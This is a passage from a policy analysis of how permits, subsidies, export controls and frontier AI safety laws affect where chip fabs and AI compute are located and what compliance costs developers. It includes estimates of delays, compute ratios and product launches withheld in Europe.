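*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the usual evidence that American rules slow down fabs. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 new fabs between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days worldwide, 584 in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas. The average for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the average for Chinese fabs fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

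An article in American Affairs attributes the slow American pace above all to regulation, particularly the Clean Air Act. VerWey's construction times can't establish this, because he counts from the start of construction. Companies need their main air permit before then, so the 918 days don't include the wait for it. The delay in his data must have come mostly from problems during construction, such as harder engineering, a shortage of skilled workers, or permits for later changes. American builders had also lost practice, with 22 new fabs in the 2010s compared with 55 in the 1990s.

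An executive at Exyte, which builds fabs, says Taiwanese crews need less detailed blueprints because they know every step, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The article also describes Taiwan's regulation as efficient and calls for faster permits in the United States and Europe. But speed alone does not determine where fabs go. Southeast Asia was the slowest region in VerWey's data, at 781 days, yet Singapore attracted 14 international chip companies with sites that already had power, roads and chilled water.

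VerWey also gives more direct evidence by citing a 2017 White House report, which found that air permits could take 12–18 months for some large projects. That wait is a real burden in an industry that until recently introduced a new generation of chips every 12–18 months.

His best example shows how a government can reduce the delay and keep the limit. Intel used to need a new review for many equipment changes at its fab in Aloha, Oregon. Regulators gave it a flexible permit that capped the fab's total emissions and let the company change equipment freely under the cap. Intel made 150–200 changes and saved hundreds of working days. Its representatives said that without the permit it would probably have moved production to another state, Ireland or Israel. Companies have an incentive to make such claims, but this one is more credible than most because Intel already owned fabs in those places.

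### The 2024 exemption

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. A company that builds a fab with its own money on its own land usually doesn't need such a review. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered chipmakers federal grants, which could count as federal decisions and so require one. CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* described the uncertainty over how the rules would apply. VerWey had already warned that full environmental impact statements took an average of 4.5 years. That average covers 1,276 statements for federal projects of every kind, and many projects need only a shorter assessment.

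In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a law that exempted many subsidised fabs from environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It covered fabs that started construction by the end of that year or received grants worth no more than a tenth of the project's cost. Companies still needed air and water permits. Trinity Consultants, an environmental consultancy, reports that projects on federal land can still face a NEPA review, and that the review of one such fab took more than a year.

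Congress therefore removed a delay that its own subsidy had threatened to create. The exemption is poor evidence about why fabs went to Asia in earlier decades, when American chipmakers had no such grants to trigger a review. It may also do harm, since nobody has to study the combined effects of an exempt fab on its surroundings before construction begins. TechInsights' *When Green and Growth Compete* raises the question of whether companies will give less attention to the environment as a result.

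### TSMC's return to America

TSMC announced its first advanced American fab in 2020 and began building it near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2021. The federal government later awarded the company $6.6 billion for three fabs, according to NIST, the standards agency that runs the grant programme. The award covered about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend, and a federal tax credit for chip factories covered considerably more. The company has since raised its planned investment to $265 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) describe the site as of early December 2026.

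| Plant | Status |
|---|---|
| First fab | Has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Building finished; 3-nanometre production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due from September 2027; production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no production date |
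| Advanced packaging | Early construction work began in 2026 |

(Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip.)

Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC could not find enough skilled staff to install its equipment, and that workers struggled with safety and management problems. The company postponed full production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025 and reached an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023. Labour problems caused these delays, not environmental permits. According to the City of Phoenix, the fab then reached yields (the share of chips that work) comparable with those in Taiwan. TSMC has thus moved its manufacturing skill across the Pacific within a few years. Northvolt and A123 never managed this with batteries, but they had to learn a process, whereas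 TSMC was teaching its own to a new site.

People disagree about what persuaded TSMC to expand. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the company's Q2 2026 earnings call that the latest $100 billion investment would meet demand from American customers, and he thanked federal, state and city governments for their support. Customers had already urged the company to speed up its second fab, and Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that TSMC moved it up from 2028 to the second half of 2027. The US government credits a trade deal it announced with Taiwan in January 2026, according to NIST. When TSMC announced an earlier $100 billion investment in March 2025, President Trump noted that chips from Taiwan would face a 25% tariff, CBS News reported, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the tariffs for the decision.

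These explanations all concern demand, money or trade. The air and water laws that apply to an Arizona fab stayed in force, and TSMC had committed to three fabs before the 2024 exemption became law. As in the solar industry, factories returned when governments changed the economics and left most safety rules unchanged.

But American production still costs more. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs, of which Arizona has the most, to reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 points later. With a gross margin of 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, TSMC can absorb the extra cost, unlike a solar manufacturer that earns almost nothing on each panel. TrendForce reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes money, with income of about NT$14.6 billion (roughly $450 million) in the same quarter.

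Most production of advanced chips will stay in Taiwan for years. TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants there and expects about 30% of its most advanced capacity to be in Arizona once it finishes the fabs it had already announced. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes a second American site, for which the company is seeking local tax breaks. Other subsidised projects are less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* found that 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements for 18 projects, and that public records did not show whether any had received a final award by June 2026.

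Government money appears to affect how much chip investment a country attracts. A 2024 study by BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association projected that the United States would attract 28% of the world's investment in chip factories between 2024 and 2032, compared with 9% without the CHIPS Act, Converge Digest reports. The study's publisher, which also published the 2020 study, has a stake in the findings. The projection implies that a lost industry can partly return, but after about a decade and at great expense.

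### What a data centre needs

Developers of AI data centres care more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price. As a rough calculation, suppose a site uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and costs $50 billion, most of it for chips that last five years. The equipment then costs $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $530 million a year, so power that is 10% cheaper would save $53 million a year, about as much as the owner loses if the chips sit idle for two days.

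The United States is short of grid connections. Utilities must build power lines and substations before a large customer can connect, and in 2024 the utility in Northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that some new ones might wait up to seven years. Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security work, reports in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China also keeps 80–100% more capacity than it needs at peak times, while American regional grids typically keep about 15% more.

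The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because much of the new capacity was wind and solar, which generate power only part of the time. China still clearly has more electricity to spare, but it has far less compute, so cheap and plentiful power hasn't been enough to give it the lead.

The United States has had an advantage in both capital and access to chips. Four American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, largely for AI. They are also among the first to receive Nvidia's chips.

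Local consent has a growing influence on where data centres are built. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of metered electricity, the grid operator stopped accepting most new ones around Dublin. Singapore, short of land and power, paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Many developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which soon became one of Asia's fastest-growing data centre markets. Singapore's pause is a clear case of a rule that moved computing power abroad. Customers did not have to move because data travels between Singapore and Johor almost instantly.

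### Who has the compute

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI and its co-authors published a survey of about 500 large AI computing clusters. They estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the clusters' total performance, China about 15%, and the European Union roughly 5%, with the rest in Japan, the Gulf states and elsewhere. The survey probably covered only 10–20% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies have reasons to keep quiet about their clusters. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, compared with five times in the survey.

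Each country's share includes all the chips located there, regardless of who owns or uses them. A cluster that an American company rents in Norway counts toward Norway's share, and chips that a Chinese company uses to train models in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's.

The largest new sites outside the United States and China are in the Gulf. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined the plans for its first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, and ordered large numbers of American chips.

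Unlike American sites, the Gulf states offer cheap gas and solar power, state investment funds that can pay for a campus from the start, and governments that can approve land and a grid connection without a local vote. But they lacked advanced chips, and the Biden administration had limited how many most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025 and later approved exports to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The US government therefore decided how much compute the Gulf would get, and it has treated the sales as a way to spread American technology before China can offer its own.

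### Building permits and rules on models

The rules that have influenced where chips and AI computing power are located limit what people can build and what power plants can emit. Most apply at the production site, and companies have moved to avoid them, sometimes only a short distance. Elon Musk's company xAI powered its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines, which drew protests over air pollution and a dispute about permits. For its second data centre, it placed turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators allowed temporary units to run for up to a year without an air permit.

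Laws on how developers test their models can apply wherever the training happens. California's SB 53 applies to the developer, and the EU's AI Act covers models that companies sell in the EU, so training a model in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas does not exempt a company from either law.

None of the siting decisions described here can be traced to a rule on testing or releasing models. This is limited evidence that such rules don't affect siting. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and companies choose data centre sites years ahead, so the law could have influenced few decisions so far. A stricter law might affect siting more, especially if it limited the size of training runs within a country, because companies could avoid the limit by training elsewhere.

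Rules on building data centres and rules on testing AI models call for separate decisions. A government that fears losing data centres can build power lines sooner or set deadlines for permits without changing any duty to test a model. Trump's executive order of July 2025 sped up federal permits for data centres and their power supplies in this way. Repealing SB 53, California's AI safety law, would not get a substation built sooner in Virginia. Air permits are safety rules too, and faster approval can expose neighbours to more pollution. But the harm and the benefit are both local, so officials can weigh them without settling arguments about advanced AI.

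### What export controls do

Export controls are also AI rules, and they have moved more computing power than any safety rule. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly slower chips that the limits allowed. The most important tool is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and the Netherlands has not let ASML sell one to China.

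Chhabra, of Anthropic, told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers probably produced about a hundred times as many of them. These figures may overstate the gap, because they come from testimony by the American officials who run the export controls, and Anthropic gains when its Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Still, there is little doubt that the United States leads, since Chinese developers have gone to great lengths to obtain American chips.

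The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, projected how much compute each country would add in 2026. In three scenarios that Alexander reports, the United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the United States sold China its best-value chips. In another scenario, with aggressive sales, China would add more than the United States.

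Suppose that without smuggling the United States would add 31 units of computing power and China would add 1, and that factories can't make more chips, so each chip smuggled to China is one that American companies lose. For the ratio of American to Chinese additions to fall from 31 to 10, China would need about 2.9 of the 32 units, about two-thirds of them smuggled. For it to fall to 2, China would need about 10.7 units, and the United States would lose nearly a third of what it would have added.

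Alexander compares these ratios with the effect of safety rules. He estimates that the cost of testing and disclosure would reduce an American model from a potential 10 times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. The comparison is fair for the bills he discusses, but not for a speed limit of the kind Amodei has proposed.

### What China bought and smuggled

In autumn 2025, Alexander feared sales of a chip from Nvidia's newest generation, which Trump decided against. But on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its best chip of the previous generation, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Chhabra had urged senators to oppose this six days earlier. A rule in January 2026 set the terms and capped shipments of each chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers. In February, Nvidia told investors that it had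 not yet earned anything from these sales and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in, as Chinese officials had been pressing companies to buy domestic chips. The near-parity scenario therefore did not follow from the H200 decision alone.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether the ratio of new compute in 2026 was nearer to 31 or to 10. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network they said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Amodei was still asking Washington to crack down on smuggling in September 2026, so the trade had evidently not stopped.

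Many of the chips pass through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Alexander. He blames lobbying by chip companies, which would rather not ask their customers there too many questions, and the small budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has about $50 million a year to enforce the chip controls.

Chinese companies can also get around the controls legally. The controls mainly restrict where chips go, so a company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and send its training data there. Several large Chinese developers have done this. The American controls pushed Chinese computing abroad, much as Singapore's pause pushed computing out of Singapore, while the companies and their engineers stayed in China.

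### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Critics of US export controls on AI chips argue that the controls speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Nvidia loses money from the controls, so Huang has an interest in criticizing them, but the mechanism is plausible. When Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they order from Huawei, which gains revenue and experience that help it make better chips. China's list of approved battery makers helped CATL and BYD in a similar way by excluding foreign rivals, although with chips it is the US government that is keeping its own companies out.

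Alexander replies that China would build its own chips anyway, because it has long wanted to be independent of foreign technology. He thinks it would use imported chips while developing its own. The timing supports him, since China made self-sufficiency in chips an urgent goal in 2014 and 2015, seven years before the main controls, according to Varas and colleagues. Government support for its four largest chip manufacturers exceeded 20–30% of their revenue between 2014 and 2018. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 when it became available also supports him, since a government that wanted to rely on Nvidia would have welcomed the chip.

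Alexander guesses that independence in chips ranks about fifth among China's national priorities, and he mentions the argument that a larger American lead could make it the first. He rejects this as a reason to sell chips, because doing so would shrink the lead now in the hope of a bigger one later. He also rejects the claim that Chinese developers learn to use chips better when they have fewer of them, arguing that their models are no more efficient than American ones.

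The battery comparison fails because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the best tools. Chinese battery makers could, and their output was limited mainly by orders and experience. Chinese chipmakers have plenty of orders but must make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. Export controls on chips give them customers, while controls on tools limit how many they can serve, so the two can work against each other. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made a working chip. People involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first ones.

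## What AI safety rules cost, and whether developers leave

The main laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, mostly require them to publish safety plans and report problems. None of these laws requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. The cost of complying therefore comes mainly from testing and paperwork, although some proposed stricter rules would also slow developers down.

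### What the rules require

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any risks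 from using models inside the company. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework but does not list the tests the developer must run, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it.

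Legislators loosened the bill to meet objections, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote the original bill to match California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final text uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's (New York State Senate, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), New York also requires large developers to register with its financial regulator and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The act omits California's whistleblower protections.

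The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models more widely. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

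Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

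| Rule | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties from 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
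| White House accord | Six signatories | No legal duty | None |

The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes the outside audits that California dropped. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Companies that expected audits to make them lose the race would have been unlikely to promise them, unless they thought nobody would check whether they kept the promise.

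### What a new headquarters would change

A developer cannot avoid these laws by moving its headquarters. The EU's duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so a developer in Texas must comply if it serves New Yorkers.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained, not by where it is headquartered. The law sets no threshold for how much business in California brings a company under it, so courts may have to decide. But a company that serves Californians from Austin would have a weak case for exemption.

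Parts of SB 53 work more like production-site rules. Its whistleblower protections are in California's Labor Code, so they might not cover safety staff whom a company moved to another state. The requirement to report on internal use could also be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff, offices or customers in California. But a developer would have to give up its Californian customers to avoid the reports this way, and the reports cost little by comparison.

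### Models below the threshold

Many recent models may fall outside the American laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter pointed out in reply that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶.

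SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, so its developer bears little of the cost that opponents attribute to the laws. The laws also protect the public less than their supporters intended. The EU's lower threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103–306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45–148 will exceed 10²⁶. Such forecasts depend on estimates of training compute, so Kaplan's disclosure suggests the true numbers could be lower.

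From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model. A lower threshold would cover more models and more developers, including some that can't easily afford a compliance team.

### The cost in compute

Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that AI safety rules would cost developers 1% of what they spend on training, or 2% with possible later rules. He starts from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, which he guesses are $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries at large companies, he puts the cost of similar testing there at $25 million. That is at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion he expects the next generation of models to cost to train. People he asked at AI companies said that complexity, staff and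 delay would matter more, so he raised his estimate to 1%.

If a safety rule raises a developer's costs by 2%, the developer can buy about 2% less compute with the same budget. The tenfold American compute advantage that Alexander assumes would then fall to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

He also equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, then

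time lost = T · log₁₀(1 + b)

where T is one to two years. The table applies both formulas to his estimate and to heavier burdens.

| Added cost | American model compared with China's best | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times as large | 2–3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
| 25% | 8 times | 5–10 weeks |
| 100% | 5 times | 4–7 months |

Alexander considers a 10% burden, in case his estimate is ten times too low, and then ten such burdens. Together, the ten would double the cost of training (last row), which could matter in a close race. The laws in force add far less than that.

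A 2% burden causes a delay of three to six days whether the American advantage starts at tenfold or twofold, though a few days matter more when the lead is short. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. That is consistent with a large American advantage, but it is only one comparison, and Chinese developers also use American chips, some of them in other countries.

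The same $25 million could be a larger share of the cost of a cheaper training run. The original RAISE bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). If a run of that size costs about $100 million, $25 million of testing adds 25% to its cost, which is 250 times Alexander's figure for testing alone.

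This overstates the burden, because a company can use the same testing team for several models and spends much of its compute on experiments before the final run. For a company that spends $5 billion a year on research, the $25 million is 0.5% of its budget, which would set it back a day or two. If complexity and delay multiply the cost by ten, as Alexander's contacts suggested, the burden is 5%, or one to two weeks. The burden is heavier for a company just above the $500 million line, because $25 million is about 5% of its revenue.

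Kaplan's article gives another reason to be careful with these numbers. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. If so, losing some money for chips matters less than the formula implies, and taking researchers away from their work matters more. A safety rule that occupied a company's best engineers for a month could slow its progress more than the compliance budget suggests. SB 53 mostly requires documents that other staff can write, and its disclosures can go in the system cards (descriptions of a model's abilities and risks) that developers already publish.

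### What a hold on release would cost

No current American or EU rule delays a model's release for a fixed period, but a legislature could pass one. New York's June 2025 bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the final law dropped that provision. China's security assessment delayed the release of Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months.

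A 90-day hold on release would delay American developers 15 to 30 times as long as a 2% burden would. The hold would use up a smaller share of their lead if that lead is long.

| American lead | Share used by a 30-day hold | Share used by a 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 99% |
| 6 months | 16% | 49% |
| 12 months | 8% | 25% |
| 24 months | 4% | 12% |

These shares are based on a single delay. Delays from release holds do not add up if the developer keeps working on the next model during each hold. After four models, each held for 90 days, its customers are 90 days behind where they would have been, rather than 360.

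The delay grows if the developer may not use the new model internally during the hold, because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Suppose a company needs each model to build the next and would otherwise finish one every six months. A 90-day ban on internal use would stretch the cycle to nine months, so the company would make eight months of progress a year. It would lose a six-month lead in 18 months to a rival that kept the six-month cycle. In practice, the loss would be smaller because its researchers could do some of the work with the previous model.

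A 90-day hold on release could also slow the rival. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that slower American development would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less advanced technology to steal. A Chinese developer that relies on distillation cannot start until the American model is available, so the hold could delay both developers by similar amounts. It would still shorten the American lead over a rival that develops its own methods or relies on open research.

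A delay would also reduce sales revenue. If prices fall about tenfold a year, in line with OpenAI's figure for costs, a model that reaches customers 30 days late sells for about 17% less than it would have on time, and one that is 90 days late for about 43% less. The developer saves some money because running the model also becomes cheaper.

Stricter proposals would slow development directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable, with auditors verifying how the compute is used. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on such work, so the cap is a 4.3-fold reduction. That would mean a delay of 8–15 months by Alexander's conversion, which roughly agrees with their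 estimate.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. Nobody can say in advance how long such a limit would delay companies, because it would last until researchers reached a safety goal.

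### Threats to leave

Companies can respond to a rule by moving jobs or their whole business out of the country, or they can stay and either withhold a product from local customers or release it there later. The country loses something different in each case. Companies that threatened to leave have often withheld or delayed products instead.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Abiri cites Reuters' report of the remark as an example of companies using competition to resist regulation. Two days after the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September.

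Altman was worried that the draft law would treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, which would have brought heavier duties. OpenAI lobbied against that, *TIME* reported in June 2023, and the final law gave general-purpose models their own, lighter rules. His threat to leave may have helped to change the law. OpenAI stayed in Europe, but that shows only that it could tolerate the final version, not whether it would have accepted the draft.

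In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying Europe was on the wrong path with AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta still has to comply with the law and continues to sell in Europe.

California heard similar warnings about SB 1047, its earlier testing bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that developers would gain nothing by moving because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California. Engineers might still have left, for example to start companies in places with a friendlier reputation, even if the law would still have applied to them. Governor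 Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither prediction was tested.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was a partial test of whether developers leave. Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed it and published its compliance framework in December 2025. No large developer is known to have left California because of the law. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, but that resulted from a merger, and SB 53 covers the company wherever its headquarters are.

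SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, so this outcome doesn't show that companies would have stayed under the stricter bill. Yet at least one developer covered by SB 53 wants more regulation, since Anthropic's Amodei has proposed a stricter federal law. A firm close to leaving over SB 53 would be unlikely to ask for stricter rules nationwide. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is the company's own account.

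### Products withheld and delayed in Europe

Europe has more evidence on withholding and delaying. Companies have launched several AI products there late, and a few not at all.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Main rule at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Already available | Offline for four weeks in April 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
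| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excludes European developers | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named no single rule |

Four of the six products ran into problems with data protection law, and none was held up by tests of dangerous capabilities. Other causes affected the release dates too. Apple had to add support for more European languages, and OpenAI also held Sora back in Britain, which is outside the EU. Still, the delays were a loss for Europeans, who got some products months after Americans did. People who cite the delays are right that companies respond to market-access rules, but these companies stayed in Europe and later released most of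 the products there.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models have not produced a similar pattern so far. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe on 7 August 2025, the same day as elsewhere and five days after those duties began. But the Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026, and companies may be more cautious once they face a possible fine of 3% of turnover.

### Many state laws at once

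American companies complain more about the number of state laws than about any one of them. The December 2025 executive order warned of "50 discordant" state standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws that year. A company has to work out which of them apply to it.

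Whether fifty state laws would cost developers much more than one depends on how similar the laws are. Suppose that complying with California's SB 53 costs 1% of a developer's budget. If the other 49 states passed near-copies, and each added a twentieth of that cost, the total would be about 3.5%. If every state required different tests and documents, each as costly as California's, the total would be 50%.

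So far the two states with frontier AI laws have kept their rules compatible, which is cheaper for developers. A developer can meet both states' reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, and Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California procedures. Both laws also let regulators accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, but no such standard exists yet. California bars its cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk.

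The number of laws is a good reason to make them consistent but a weaker reason to remove their requirements, because a single federal law with the same duties would avoid most of the duplicated work.

### Rules for businesses that use AI

The burden on small firms comes mainly from rules on the uses of AI. The frontier laws exempt them from most duties. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework. The EU's AI Act classes much smaller models as general-purpose, so some startups have to document theirs.

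Alexander's main example of a harmful rule is the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which he feared would leave some markets to one large company with good lawyers. He does not mention that the act exempted organisations with fewer than 50 employees from the annual assessments if they did not train the system on their own data, though they still had to notify people. Such an exemption can itself discourage companies from growing past 50 employees, as French labour rules did. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody measured its costs.

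When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of the EU's comparable rules, which cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education. For a system worth about €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000–7,000 and checks on that compliance another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. The Act also requires a quality management system, and a study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000–330,000 for a company that did not have one.

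Suppose a small company sells ten such systems a year, for a total of €1.7 million. The quality management system alone would cost 11–19% of that. In studies of pollution rules, increases of 2 or 3 percentage points were enough to matter in some industries. The company could not avoid the cost by moving to Switzerland, because it would still have to comply to sell in the EU. It would be more likely to drop the product or leave it to a larger competitor that already has a quality management system.

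These costs are a good reason to give small firms simpler requirements or shared testing services, which the EU has only partly done. They do not show whether the rules are worth having.

### Europe's postponement

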